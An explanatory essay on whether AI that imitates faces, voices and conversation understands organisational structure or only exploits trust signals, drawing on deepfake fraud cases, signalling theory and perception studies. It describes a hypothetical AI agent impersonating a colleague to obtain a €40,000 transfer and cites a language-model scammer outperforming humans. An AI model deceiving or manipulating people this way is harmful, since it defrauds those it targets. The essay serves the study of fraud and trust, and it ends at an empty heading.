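# Whether AI that imitates human social cues understands social structure or only exploits trust signals

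## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can imitate many of the signs people use to recognise and trust one another. Programs copy a voice from recordings, put one person's face on another's in video, and hold long written conversations as a friend or colleague would. Some researchers think these systems only reproduce surface signs. Others think that at least the language models among them have picked up a working knowledge of how human groups operate, including who ranks above whom, who owes a favour, and what the rules allow.

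In a hypothetical case, an AI system that writes all its own messages joins a company's group chat using the name and face of Marta, who works in procurement. It asks Tom, an accounts clerk, to pay a supplier €40,000 before the end of the day, and he pays.

Two explanations fit. The system may simply have produced features that staff associate with a trusted colleague, such as Marta's photograph, her way of signing off and a plausible deadline, which would require no representation of the company. Alternatively, the system may represent that Tom can release payments of this size alone, that he trusts Marta after years of working with her, and that a refusal would lead Tom to ring the real Marta, and it may have chosen the person, the sum and the hour accordingly. The chat log would look the same either way, so the success of the imitation is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

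Real frauds come close to this case, with one important difference. In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message apparently from Intesa's chief executive. Reuters's *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reported that a call in the AI-cloned voice of a senior lawyer followed, and that Fideuram sent €95 million abroad, of which about €36 million is still missing. The pretext relied on the tie between a parent company and its subsidiary. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the message claimed that urgent transfers from Fideuram's treasury would save a foreign deal that mattered to Intesa.

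An indictment in New York suggests that people, rather than the AI, devise the stories used in such schemes. ABC News reported in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) that prosecutors accuse three people of stealing about $129 million. The defendants allegedly wrote to accounting departments in the chief executive's name, used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes image, and then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, played by one of the defendants from a handwritten script. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* describes a line in the script for employees who wondered whether anyone else had signed the nondisclosure agreement. The lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. Whoever wrote that line foresaw that a doubtful employee would turn to a colleague. In a separate case, the U.S. Department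 of Justice alleges that a recruited impostor used an AI program to appear as a former employee on a video call with the personnel department.

If the charges are right, AI supplied the likeness in these cases and people supplied the knowledge of the organisation, so the success of the frauds is not evidence that the AI understood anything. But language models can also conduct the conversations. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites an experiment with week-long conversations in which 46% of people complied with a request from a language model playing the scammer, compared with 18% for human operators. When no human writes the messages, the question about Marta's double applies to the model itself.

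### Cues, signals and trust

A *cue* is an observable feature from which others draw conclusions, whether or not it exists for that purpose. A hoarse voice on the telephone is a cue that the speaker has a cold. A *signal*, such as a driver's flashing indicator, is a feature or act that exists because of its effect on those who perceive it, the *receivers*. *The Indexical Voice*, a paper on vocal communication in humans and other primates, describes this as the difference between information "given off" and information "given".

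Biologists define signals more strictly. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) uses Scott-Phillips's definition, in which a signal must affect the behaviour of other organisms, must have evolved because of that effect, and must work because the receivers' response evolved too. A predator's height frightens its prey but did not evolve for that reason, so it is only a cue. A push moves its target without any evolved response, and Smit classes it as coercion. Cues can also become signals. Bared teeth at first merely preceded a bite, but animals that noticed them could flee or threaten back in time, and selection on both sides then made teeth-baring a threat display. The looser definition is more useful for AI, because uniforms, letterheads and synthetic voices all exist for their effect on people, although natural selection shaped none of them.

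A *trust signal* is a cue or signal that people treat as evidence of honesty, competence, authority or membership. For example, hospital patients who see someone in a white coat infer that the person has medical training. *From Manifesta to Krypta*, which models how software agents might judge strangers, calls the observable properties manifesta and the hidden features behind them krypta.

Ashraf sorts the trust signals that fraudsters manufacture into five kinds:

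- biometric, such as a familiar face or voice
- institutional, such as a job title or a reference to the usual approval procedure
- contextual, such as the name of a current project
- social proof, such as several apparent colleagues on one call
- provenance, such as credentials that certify where a file came from

Ashraf finds all five in a Hong Kong case of January 2024, in which a finance employee transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference made up of pre-recorded deepfakes. The scheme comes from a practitioner, and that case is its one worked example. It is still useful here because it separates copying a face, which takes no knowledge of a company, from citing the right approval procedure, which takes some, even if only a stolen list of names.

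### Structure, minds and models

*Social structure* is the lasting pattern of relationships, ranks, roles, norms and institutions that connects the members of a group. A family in which the grandmother decides where everyone spends the holidays has a social structure, even if nobody has written it down. Companies put much of theirs in writing, and those rules can stop a fraud even when every trust signal has worked. *‘Do it now’* (Chua, 2026) describes a Singapore healthcare firm whose chief financial officer took orders in a Microsoft Teams chat from scammers posing as the chairman and the managing director. She almost transferred $120,000, but the firm required a physical signature on every payment slip, which the scammers could not provide by chat.

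A system can also have a place in a social structure without understanding that structure. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that delegation and organisational rules can give a machine's outputs authority even when the machine has no human-like understanding of its role.

*Theory of mind* is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. For example, you use it when you move the car keys and expect your spouse to look for them in the old place. Psychologists test for it with the *false-belief task*. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the classic form in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A child watches a character put an object in one place, sees the object moved while the character is away, and then indicates where the character will look for it. Theory of mind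 concerns the mental states of individuals, so a new employee may read a colleague's moods well without knowing that large payments need a second signature.

*Cue-following* means choosing behaviour by rules that link surface features to responses, with no representation of what lies behind them. A guest at a formal dinner who picks up whichever fork the neighbour picks up is cue-following. A *structural model* is an internal representation of relationships, roles and norms that a system uses to predict and act in new cases. An assistant uses one when they hear that the finance director has resigned and work out who can sign contracts on Monday and which of the deputies will take offence. In familiar situations a long enough list of rules can pass for a structural model, but the guest's rule stops working if the neighbour leaves the table.

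From here on, understanding a social structure means having a structural model of it. Philosophers and psychologists have other accounts of understanding, and in some of them successful behaviour is enough.

*Exploitation* means using a receiver's trust against the receiver's interests. A mechanic exploits a customer's trust by selling a repair the car does not need. This definition does not specify how much the exploiter knows about the receiver.

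### Two questions in one

Whether an AI understands social structure and whether it exploits trust signals are separate questions, though people usually present them as alternatives. The first concerns what the system represents, and the second concerns whose interests its behaviour serves. Any answer to the first is compatible with any answer to the second.

| | Exploitation present | Exploitation absent |
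|---|---|---|
| **Understanding present** | A fraudster works out whom a clerk obeys and what would make the clerk check, and obtains a transfer. | A secretary uses the same kind of knowledge to get an urgent invoice to the one manager who may approve it. |
| **Understanding absent** | A flower without nectar draws in insects that visit it for food. | A simple program sends payment reminders signed "Sally from accounts", and customers pay what they owe. |

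The flower example comes from *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals*. Most flowers and pollinators both gain from the exchange, but some plants exploit the pollinator's preference without offering a reward. For an insect, "trust" means only a readiness to act on a colour or a scent. Still, the case shows that a receiver can lose by responding to a signal even when the sender has no model of anything.

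Sally is a variation on the business practice of giving automation a name, a job title and a personality. *When AI becomes 'Sally from accounts'* (Sandle, 2026) warns that this makes automation easier to use and could also make machines "dangerously easy to trust". Nobody in that cell of the table has lost anything yet. But people already trust the program, and a later change in what it requests would move the case one cell to the left, even if the program's understanding stayed the same.

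Whether an AI system counts as exploiting trust can also depend on who operates it. A voice-cloning program works the same way when it reads a bedtime story as when it impersonates a lawyer, but in the second case the exploiter is the person who typed the words. An AI that selects its own targets and arguments is harder to classify, and judging whether it understands social structure or exploits trust then requires evidence about the system itself.

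### How language models come by their abilities

A *language model* is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict text. Keller and Eisenmann describe the process. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), across an enormous collection of internet documents. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo and Churina (2026) report trust cues in the internal activity of three small models. The cues differed between texts of high and low perceived trustworthiness, and Yeo and Churina attribute them to this first stage of training. Developers then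 train the network further on examples of instructions and suitable answers. Human raters label its outputs by how well they match the desired behaviour, and another round of training makes preferred outputs more frequent. Some models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer.

Generating a face or a voice is a different task from predicting text. Developers train the generator on images or recordings, and it does well when its output looks like the face or sounds like the speaker. Whether the face belongs to a chairman or a trainee doesn't affect the match, but rank often matters in predicting text. A network can better continue the sentence "The director was on leave, so the contract went to" if it has learned something about deputies, although word frequencies alone may be enough for a fairly good prediction. Training on text can therefore lead a network to learn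 about social structure, but experiments have to establish whether it did. A single product can do both tasks. Many of the strongest language models also turn images and sound into tokens, and the system that posed as Marta could combine a language model for the conversation with separate generators for the face and voice. That system also takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or using software, so it counts as an *agent*.

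### Understanding and consciousness

Keller and Eisenmann note that neither "understanding" nor "consciousness" has a definition that everyone accepts. The words still mean different things, since a system might have an accurate model of a company's chain of command and no experiences at all. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), a proposal about what general machine intelligence would consist of, treats the claim that intelligence entails subjective experience as a contested assumption, and adds that nobody can measure consciousness directly. A system's model of social structure is easier to investigate, because researchers can change who holds which role in a story, see whether the system's predictions change as they should, and examine the network's internal activity while it answers.

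*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) considers AI agents whose humanlike behaviour looks like mere role play, and allows that investigators might find underlying mechanisms functionally equivalent to the neural mechanisms of human behaviour. Finding such mechanisms would be strong evidence of understanding. It would be evidence of experience only to someone who already believes that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. The experiments on present AI systems test predictions, choices and internal representations, so they mainly provide evidence about understanding.

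## Why trust signals work and how cheap imitation defeats them

A clerk who trusts a familiar voice or an official letterhead is usually right, because impostors have found them hard to produce. *Signalling theory* is the study of when such trust is justified. The economist Michael Spence introduced it into economics in 1973 to explain why people take degrees in fields they are unlikely to work in. Finishing the degree shows employers an ability that a weaker candidate cannot fake, according to the summary in *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025).

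The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied similar reasoning in 1975 to animal traits that seem to harm their owners. Thomson's gazelles, for example, leap high into the air when wild dogs are near, which wastes energy. In field observations cited by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, the dogs were more likely to chase gazelles that leapt less often, and gazelles that leapt more intensively were more likely to escape a chase. In 1990 Alan Grafen showed mathematically that such signals can stay honest under natural selection if they burden weaker animals more. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, gives the standard example of the peacock's tail, which uses up energy and exposes the bird to predators, so only a fit peacock can sustain a large one.

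### The condition for an honest signal

Let *g* be what a sender gains when the receiver believes the signal, *h* what the signal costs an honest sender, and *f* what it costs a faker. The signal separates the two groups when

h < g < f

A trust signal works when honest senders gain by sending it and fakers lose. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to a supplier, and the buyer asks for an audit certificate. A firm with orderly books pays 20 for the audit. A firm without them would have to invent years of records, at a cost of 150. The honest firm gains 80 and the dishonest one would lose 50, so only honest firms apply. If software can then produce a convincing certificate for 1, the dishonest firm gains 99, and the buyer can no longer use the certificate to tell the two firms apart.

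| | Honest cost | Faking cost | Honest sender's net gain | Faker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking is expensive | 20 | 150 | 80 | −50 |
| Both costs halve | 10 | 75 | 90 | 25 |
| Faking is nearly free | 20 | 1 | 80 | 99 |

The middle row illustrates a case that Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss. If AI halves the cost for everyone, some difference between the groups remains, so the signal still partly works. Here the certificate no longer protects a contract worth 100, but it still works for contracts worth between 10 and 75. As imitation gets cheaper, the signal therefore fails first where the most money is at stake.

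The inequality also shows that an honest sender needs little or no effort to send the signal. Marta from procurement can mention yesterday's lunch with Tom without any effort, and the signal works because a stranger would have to make an effort to find out about the lunch.

In another version of the theory, everyone gives up the same amount to send the signal but expects a different benefit. Imagine an unpaid training course that takes time worth 60 to each applicant. Someone who plans to stay with the firm for years gains 100 from being hired, and someone who plans to leave within months gains 30, so only the first applicant takes the course. If an AI agent can complete the course for 1, both will appear to have taken it.

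Some signals are cheap to make and stay honest because other members of the group punish fakers. Marsili describes sparrows whose plumage carries a badge of dominance. Other birds harass, fight or exclude a sparrow whose badge turns out to be misleading. People do something similar through reputation, and gossip spreads the news of a lie well beyond its first victim. The cost of faking then has two parts:

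f = m + q × L

Here *m* is the cost of making the fake, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *L* the loss that follows. With *m* = 1, *q* = 30% and *L* = 500, faking costs 151 on average, so a forger would expect to lose money trying to win a contract worth 100, even though the forgery itself costs almost nothing. If anonymity reduces the chance of getting caught to 1%, the average cost of faking falls to 6. Marsili lists anonymous and unaccountable sources among the features of online communication that weaken the incentive to be truthful. AI forgery does the most damage where sources are anonymous or unaccountable, because the cost of making the fake was often the only protection there.

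### What a receiver should believe

The inequality describes senders. A receiver needs to know how likely it is that a sender who shows the signal is honest, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(honest | signal) = P(signal | honest) × P(honest) ÷ [P(signal | honest) × P(honest) + P(signal | faker) × P(faker)]

Suppose 900 of 1,000 senders are honest and the other 100 are fakers. If 95% of the honest senders and 5% of the fakers show a trust signal, 855 of the 860 senders who show it are honest, so a receiver who sees it should be about 99.4% confident that the sender is honest. If imitation becomes easy and 95% of the fakers show the signal too, 855 of the 950 senders who show it are honest, and that confidence falls back to 90%, the same as before the receiver looked. A missing signal also stops being informative. It was a good reason for suspicion when only 45 of the 140 senders without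 the signal were honest, but after the change 45 of 50 are honest.

A receiver who doesn't notice the change will still assume that a sender who shows the signal is 99.4% likely to be genuine. This amounts to expecting one faker in every 172 such senders, when the actual rate is now one in ten.

A signal should make the receiver more suspicious if fakers show it more often than honest people do. If 900 of 1,000 senders are honest, and 60% of the honest senders and 95% of the fakers show the signal, then 540 of the 635 senders who show it are honest. Seeing the signal should therefore lower the receiver's confidence that a sender is honest from 90% to 85%. This scenario is plausible, since people in several experiments rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones.

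### Evidence of thought and care

Many trust signals consist of mental effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term *mental proof* for an observable action that certifies a fact about someone's mind, such as what they know, value or intend. People need such proof most when they can't rely on reputation, norms or courts, for example at the start of a friendship or job.

One kind of mental proof is a costly signal that takes attention to produce. Attention works well for this because people can't buy more of their own, and an hour spent on one person's problem can't be spent on anything else. The other kind, *proof of knowledge*, comes from cryptography. A person shows that they know something by doing something they would be very unlikely to manage without that knowledge. Such a test has to let every sincere person pass and stop nearly every pretender.

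A good apology gives evidence of both understanding and care. To name what happened, who suffered and which norm was broken, the offender needs an accurate picture of the injured person's situation. Thinking this through also takes time, which suggests that the offender values the friendship. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that both kinds of evidence are needed. An apology fails if it is heartfelt but addresses the wrong offence, or if it is accurate but obviously rushed.

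When a language model can write an apology from a one-line prompt, the text no longer shows that the sender made an effort or understood the harm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo extend the argument to job applications, technical interviews and volunteers on crisis hotlines. They expect people without institutional backing to lose the most. A student from a country with no working system of credentials could once get a professor's attention with a thoughtful email, while a student at a famous university has other ways to get it. They also concede that signalling can be wasteful, as Spence pointed out, so people may sometimes be better off when a signal stops working.

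Experiments support parts of Wojtowicz and DeDeo's theory. The pair cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher, in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, if its sender had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar had no such effect. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested whether an AI label makes people think worse of the sender or only makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. Participants read a message from a friend, John, about a neighbourhood event that had gone badly, and judged how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write it. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. A result of 0.5 means that the message does not help to tell warm people from cold ones, just as a signal gives no reason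 to change one's trust if honest senders and fakers show it equally often. The label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and a message blaming the participant weaker evidence of coldness. The second result would be hard to explain if people simply disliked the use of AI.

All of this depends on the receiver knowing that AI was involved. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what happens when the receiver doesn't know. They gave 647 people in the United States an imaginary email and told them either that the sender had written it, that AI had written it, that its origin was uncertain, or nothing at all. If people weigh the possibilities rationally, their impression of an uncertain sender should be

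I = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

If a human-written message would earn the sender 80 points and an AI-written one 40, a reader who thinks the two equally likely should give 60. But participants who heard nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions as those who knew that the sender had written every word. Even participants whom the researchers reminded that the sender might have used AI judged the sender too favourably. Yet 46% of the sample said they had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. The emails were hypothetical, and people may have become warier since, but at that time most readers resembled the receiver who keeps trusting at 99.4%.

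Proof of knowledge can also fail, even when the receiver is well informed. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked people to tell human advice on diabetes and back pain from AI-generated advice. Lived experience of the illness, which should help someone recognise a fellow patient, made no difference in the experiment, and neither did training in how to recognise AI text.

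### Faces

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that people trust AI-generated faces more than real ones. *AI wygląda uczciwiej niż człowiek. Wspaniała wiadomość dla oszustów* (2026), published by the Polish technology site Spider's Web, called this wonderful news for fraudsters, and the Indian outlet ThePrint covered the same findings. The reports are based on one study in the *Journal of Vision*, *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, led by Alexis McGuire, a doctoral student at Lancaster University.

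Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes two experiments. In the first, 169 people looked at 96 faces and said whether each was real or synthetic. They were right 58.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, a new group rated faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Real faces averaged 4.03, faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older technique, averaged 4.36, and faces from a newer diffusion model averaged 4.70. People found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces but still trusted them most. McGuire suggests that people may judge realism and trustworthiness through separate psychological mechanisms. If so, a fake face can gain trust without looking completely real.

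The finding extends 2022 work by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, who also took part in the new study. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that 315 people sorted real faces from GAN faces with 48% accuracy, and another 219 reached 59% after training. A third group rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones, with averages of 4.82 and 4.48 according to Scientific American. The 2026 experiments drew on the same real and GAN faces. The newer raters were less trusting overall, but the gap between the two kinds of face hardly changed (0.34 points in 2022 and 0.33 in 2026). The gap between diffusion faces and real ones was twice as large, at 0.67.

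The headlines overstate these figures. Participants rated portraits of strangers with no story attached, and they didn't have to act on their ratings by, for example, lending someone money. Two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale is a modest advantage for one picture, though it could matter to someone who sends the picture to thousands of people.

Nightingale and Farid suggested that people trust synthetic faces because they resemble the average face, which people tend to find trustworthy. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this by measuring 478 points on each of the 1,200 faces in the set. The synthetic faces were closer to the average, but closeness to the average didn't affect whether people could tell real from fake. It was associated with higher trust in only 10 of the 24 combinations of source, gender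 and race, so it is at best a partial explanation for why people trust synthetic faces.

Detection rates vary a good deal with the generator and the task. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognised only 20% of the faces made with ChatGPT as synthetic and 62% of the real images as real. Researchers at the University of Florida found that AI faces can look more authentic than photographs of real people, a bias that is stronger in older adults. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) links the effect to lower activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that helps people notice possible reasons for caution.

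People also overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated faces. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Australian National University, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 participants, 36 of whom were exceptionally good at recognising faces. However, Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy. Such training makes faking harder again, at least until a new generator removes the cues.

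### Voices

Voices seem to be harder to judge than faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge whether 40 faces and 40 voices were real or synthetic. Half were synthetic. Participants got 65.5% of the faces right and 54.0% of the voices. Skill at one task did little to predict skill at the other. People were somewhat more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right about a voice. In both tasks they tended to answer "real", although they knew that some of the material was fake.

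By Bayes' rule, these results imply that a human-sounding voice on the telephone is almost no evidence that the caller is honest. Participants accepted about 56% of the real voices as real, but also about 49% of the clones. If 90% of callers are honest, hearing a voice that seems real should raise trust only from 90% to about 91%. For faces, the corresponding rates were 74% and 43%, so trust would rise to about 94%.

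In fraud the receiver usually asks whose voice it is, as Tom does when he wonders whether he is hearing Marta, rather than whether it is synthetic. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both judgements with 604 listeners and clones of 220 speakers. One group heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" about 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices the figure was 11%, so listeners were not giving that answer to every pair. The other group judged single clips and spotted 60.8% of the clones. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and a colleague of many years might do better.

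A voice clone can also affect how people see the speaker's character. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human recordings but, unlike some AI faces, no more real. Listeners rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some AI voices as more trustworthy. *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices* (Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff, 2025) found that people like and trust voices more when they resemble their own.

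### Which part of the system holds the social knowledge

The dominance result shows that an AI voice can give an impression of rank when there is no social relationship for its generator to represent. The voices in that experiment read sentences about rainbows, with no boss or subordinate in the recording. The experimenters chose the text and, for the voices that weren't clones, the speaker's gender, age and accent.

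An image or voice generator can supply a powerful trust signal without any model of social structure, and the way these programs learn is further evidence of this. In a GAN, one network produces images, another classifies images as real or generated, and the first is trained to make the second misclassify its output. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Neither procedure involves social rank. A generator that takes written instructions might learn to put a director in a suit, but it would only be linking a word to an appearance.

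If a fraud built on such a signal fits the victim's organisation, the knowledge of that organisation has to come from somewhere other than the signal. *Mimetic AI Systems* (Bukingolts, 2025) distinguishes the operator who uses an imitation system, the target whom it imitates, and the audience that sees or hears the result. The operator typically chooses the target and the content, then distributes the output.

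Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a robocall in which a synthetic version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues identify the people behind it as Steven Kramer, a political consultant, and Paul Carpenter, a magician who received $150 to make the recording with a commercial voice-cloning service. Somebody had to know that Democrats might listen to a Democratic president, that a primary was coming, and which telephone numbers to call. The voice-cloning service could work without this knowledge. The case also illustrates the two parts of the cost of faking, production and penalties. Making the voice cost $150, but Kramer later received a fine of $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million. A caller whom nobody could trace would have paid only the $150.

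The audience also supplies some of the social knowledge. A voter who hears the president's voice already knows what a president is and how much weight to give his words. Tom likewise knows that Marta handles the suppliers and that her requests are usually in order. A cloned voice triggers this knowledge without containing any of it.

A language model can take over some or all of the operator's work. If it only polishes messages for a person who has picked the victim and planned the approach, that person still supplies most of the social knowledge. As an agent, it could choose whom to approach, write each message, and send sentences to a voice generator to be read aloud. Some of the knowledge might still come from documents, such as a stolen staff directory that lists each person's payment limit. Suppose Tom replies that his manager is on leave, and the agent drops its request for €40,000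 and asks for a smaller sum that Tom can approve alone. The voice generator would have received only the new sentence, so the link between the manager's absence and Tom's authority must have come from the language model or the documents it was given.

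## What can be inferred from a successful imitation

When a new employee correctly answers questions about a company's approval rules, colleagues conclude that she knows the rules. The same answers from an AI system are weaker evidence, because developers trained it to produce text that resembles what people write, and it may be imitating similar answers that people have written before. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) turn this suspicion into an explicit argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*.

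### The mimicry argument

They define *mimicry* as involving an original, a mimic, and a receiver that reacts to the resemblance between them. The original has an observable feature, S1, which normally indicates a further trait, F. The mimic has a feature, S2, that resembles S1. The case counts as mimicry if the receiver's reaction explains the resemblance better than the presence of F in the mimic would.

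Monarch butterflies, for example, are toxic (F), and predators that recognise their wing pattern (S1) leave them alone. The viceroy butterfly evolved a similar pattern (S2) because predators then avoid it too. The two philosophers note that the real biology is probably more complicated than this textbook version. Their simplest artificial case is a child's toy that says "hello" when someone switches it on. When a person says "hello", it normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy has no such intention, and says it because its designers expected children to hear a greeting.

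Mimicry requires a resemblance that exists because of how a receiver reacts to it. An outsider who copies a club's hand sign to get past the doorkeeper is a mimic, since the sign works only because the doorkeeper treats it as evidence of membership. A cloud can look like a dog without mimicking one, because nobody's reaction gave the cloud its shape. The receiver doesn't have to be fooled. A parrot's owner, for example, knows that no person is speaking.

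The argument itself has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to infer that the mimic has F.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people.
3. Therefore, nobody can infer from those features alone that these systems are conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober support the second premise by pointing to the first stage of a language model's training, which rewards only a match with human text. For example, ChatGPT answers that Sacramento is the capital of California. If people had always written "San Diego", the model would answer "San Diego", wherever the state government was. If the government moved but the texts didn't change, the model would still answer "Sacramento". The match with human writing therefore explains the answer better than knowledge of California does. By contrast, when a child repeats a new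 word while looking at the object it names, the child's grasp of what the word refers to explains the utterance.

This conclusion removes one reason for believing that F is present but gives no reason to believe that F is absent. A viceroy could be toxic to some predators and still be a mimic. A mimic might even achieve the resemblance by having F, as a viceroy would if the easiest way to grow a monarch's colours were to produce a toxic chemical. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that language models might sometimes imitate people by acquiring internal states that resemble human ones. Anyone who thinks this has happened needs independent evidence of F, or an argument that S2 is impossible without it.

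### From consciousness to social structure

In this argument, F stands for consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober do not argue that AI systems fail to understand ranks, roles or norms. Replacing "is conscious" with "understands the social structure" extends their argument, and either premise could be false after the change.

The first premise still holds because it concerns mimicry in general. The paper applies the same reasoning to toxicity, the intention to greet and knowledge of a capital city. If Tom, the accounts clerk, reads a message that cites the right approval rule, he can't infer that the sender knows how approvals work, because the sender may have copied the sentence from a stolen email. But experiments can resolve this doubt more easily than doubt about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't expect any further argument about consciousness to win general agreement at present.

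The second premise is less secure. It would now have to be that many AI systems produce socially apt behaviour because it resembles human behaviour, not because they represent the structure behind it. This is true of a voice generator, but language models are harder to classify. The location of California's government is a fact outside the texts, so it could change while the texts stayed the same, but a company's hierarchy exists partly in the orders, contracts, minutes and requests for permission that people write. If all of those stayed the same, the hierarchy could hardly be very different. A network that learns to match such texts is therefore learning from part of the social structure itself.

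Later training weakens the premise further. Developers can reward a model for correct answers or for reaching a goal. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models are no longer pure mimics, but maintain that the first stage of training still explains most of the resemblance to human language. If developers reward an agent each time it gets an invoice approved, messages to the wrong manager earn no reward, so the agent's choice of manager will come to depend on who can approve invoices. The mimicry argument still applies to a single fluent message from an unknown system, but it has less force against a system that has repeatedly succeeded at tasks where the outcome depended on the real social structure.

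### How demanding the receiver is

The main objection to the argument is that if a receiver tests a mimic thoroughly enough, the easiest way for the mimic to appear to have a capacity may be to have it. A copied photograph will satisfy Tom if he looks only at the profile picture. If he asks about last month's dispute with a supplier, the impostor needs a record of it. If he asks what Marta would do if that supplier went bankrupt, the impostor needs some way to work out an answer.

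Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that some receivers could create strong pressure towards long-term memory, self-representation and linguistic understanding, because the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A mimic and its receiver can also enter an arms race, in which better detection makes faking steadily harder. At the limit, a mimic could fool a god-like receiver only by acquiring F.

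They reply that real receivers are far from god-like and a mimic only has to be good enough for its audience. The "hello" toy, for example, delights children although it can't hold a conversation. In a draft of the same title, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) also wrote that language models already performed impressive mimicry without long-term memory or sophisticated self-representation. The published version omits that sentence, which described the systems of the time. Developers can attach a memory to a language model, as in two of the experiments below.

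The objection and the reply are compatible. Together they imply that how much we can infer from a successful imitation depends on how hard the judge was to satisfy. Two well-known thought experiments show how far a system might get without understanding.

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could satisfy any judge in a conversation of limited length. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Every reply makes sense, yet the machine only searches a list. Block used the example to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

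Nobody could build this machine. If each turn allowed only 1,000 sensible sentences, a conversation of 27 sentences would have 1,000²⁷ = 10⁸¹ possible versions, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If it is, no conversation of limited length can strictly prove that the speaker understands anything. The size of the list also gives some support to the opposing view, because a real system that converses well must have found a much more compact way to produce its replies. It might use a structural model, though it might instead use a large set of shallower regularities.

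*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That behaviour could fall short when an organisation changes. If programmers completed the machine's list of replies in January, it might still name a finance director who resigned in March, unless the judge happened to mention the resignation.

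Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described the other case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and answers in one islander's place. It handles small talk well, but has trouble when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult or asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. The octopus can't connect the words "rope" and "coconut" with things, so it can't work out what would happen if someone followed the instructions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

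This argument is more convincing for coconuts than for the relationship between the islanders. The octopus has intercepted every apology, favour and refusal sent through the cable, so it could learn which of them usually gives way. It might also predict how one of them would react to a broken promise. The sociologist Harry Collins would still object that mastering a language requires being embedded in the society that speaks it. The octopus would also miss whatever the islanders never put into words, and people in most organisations leave a good deal unsaid.

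### When the judge is a stranger

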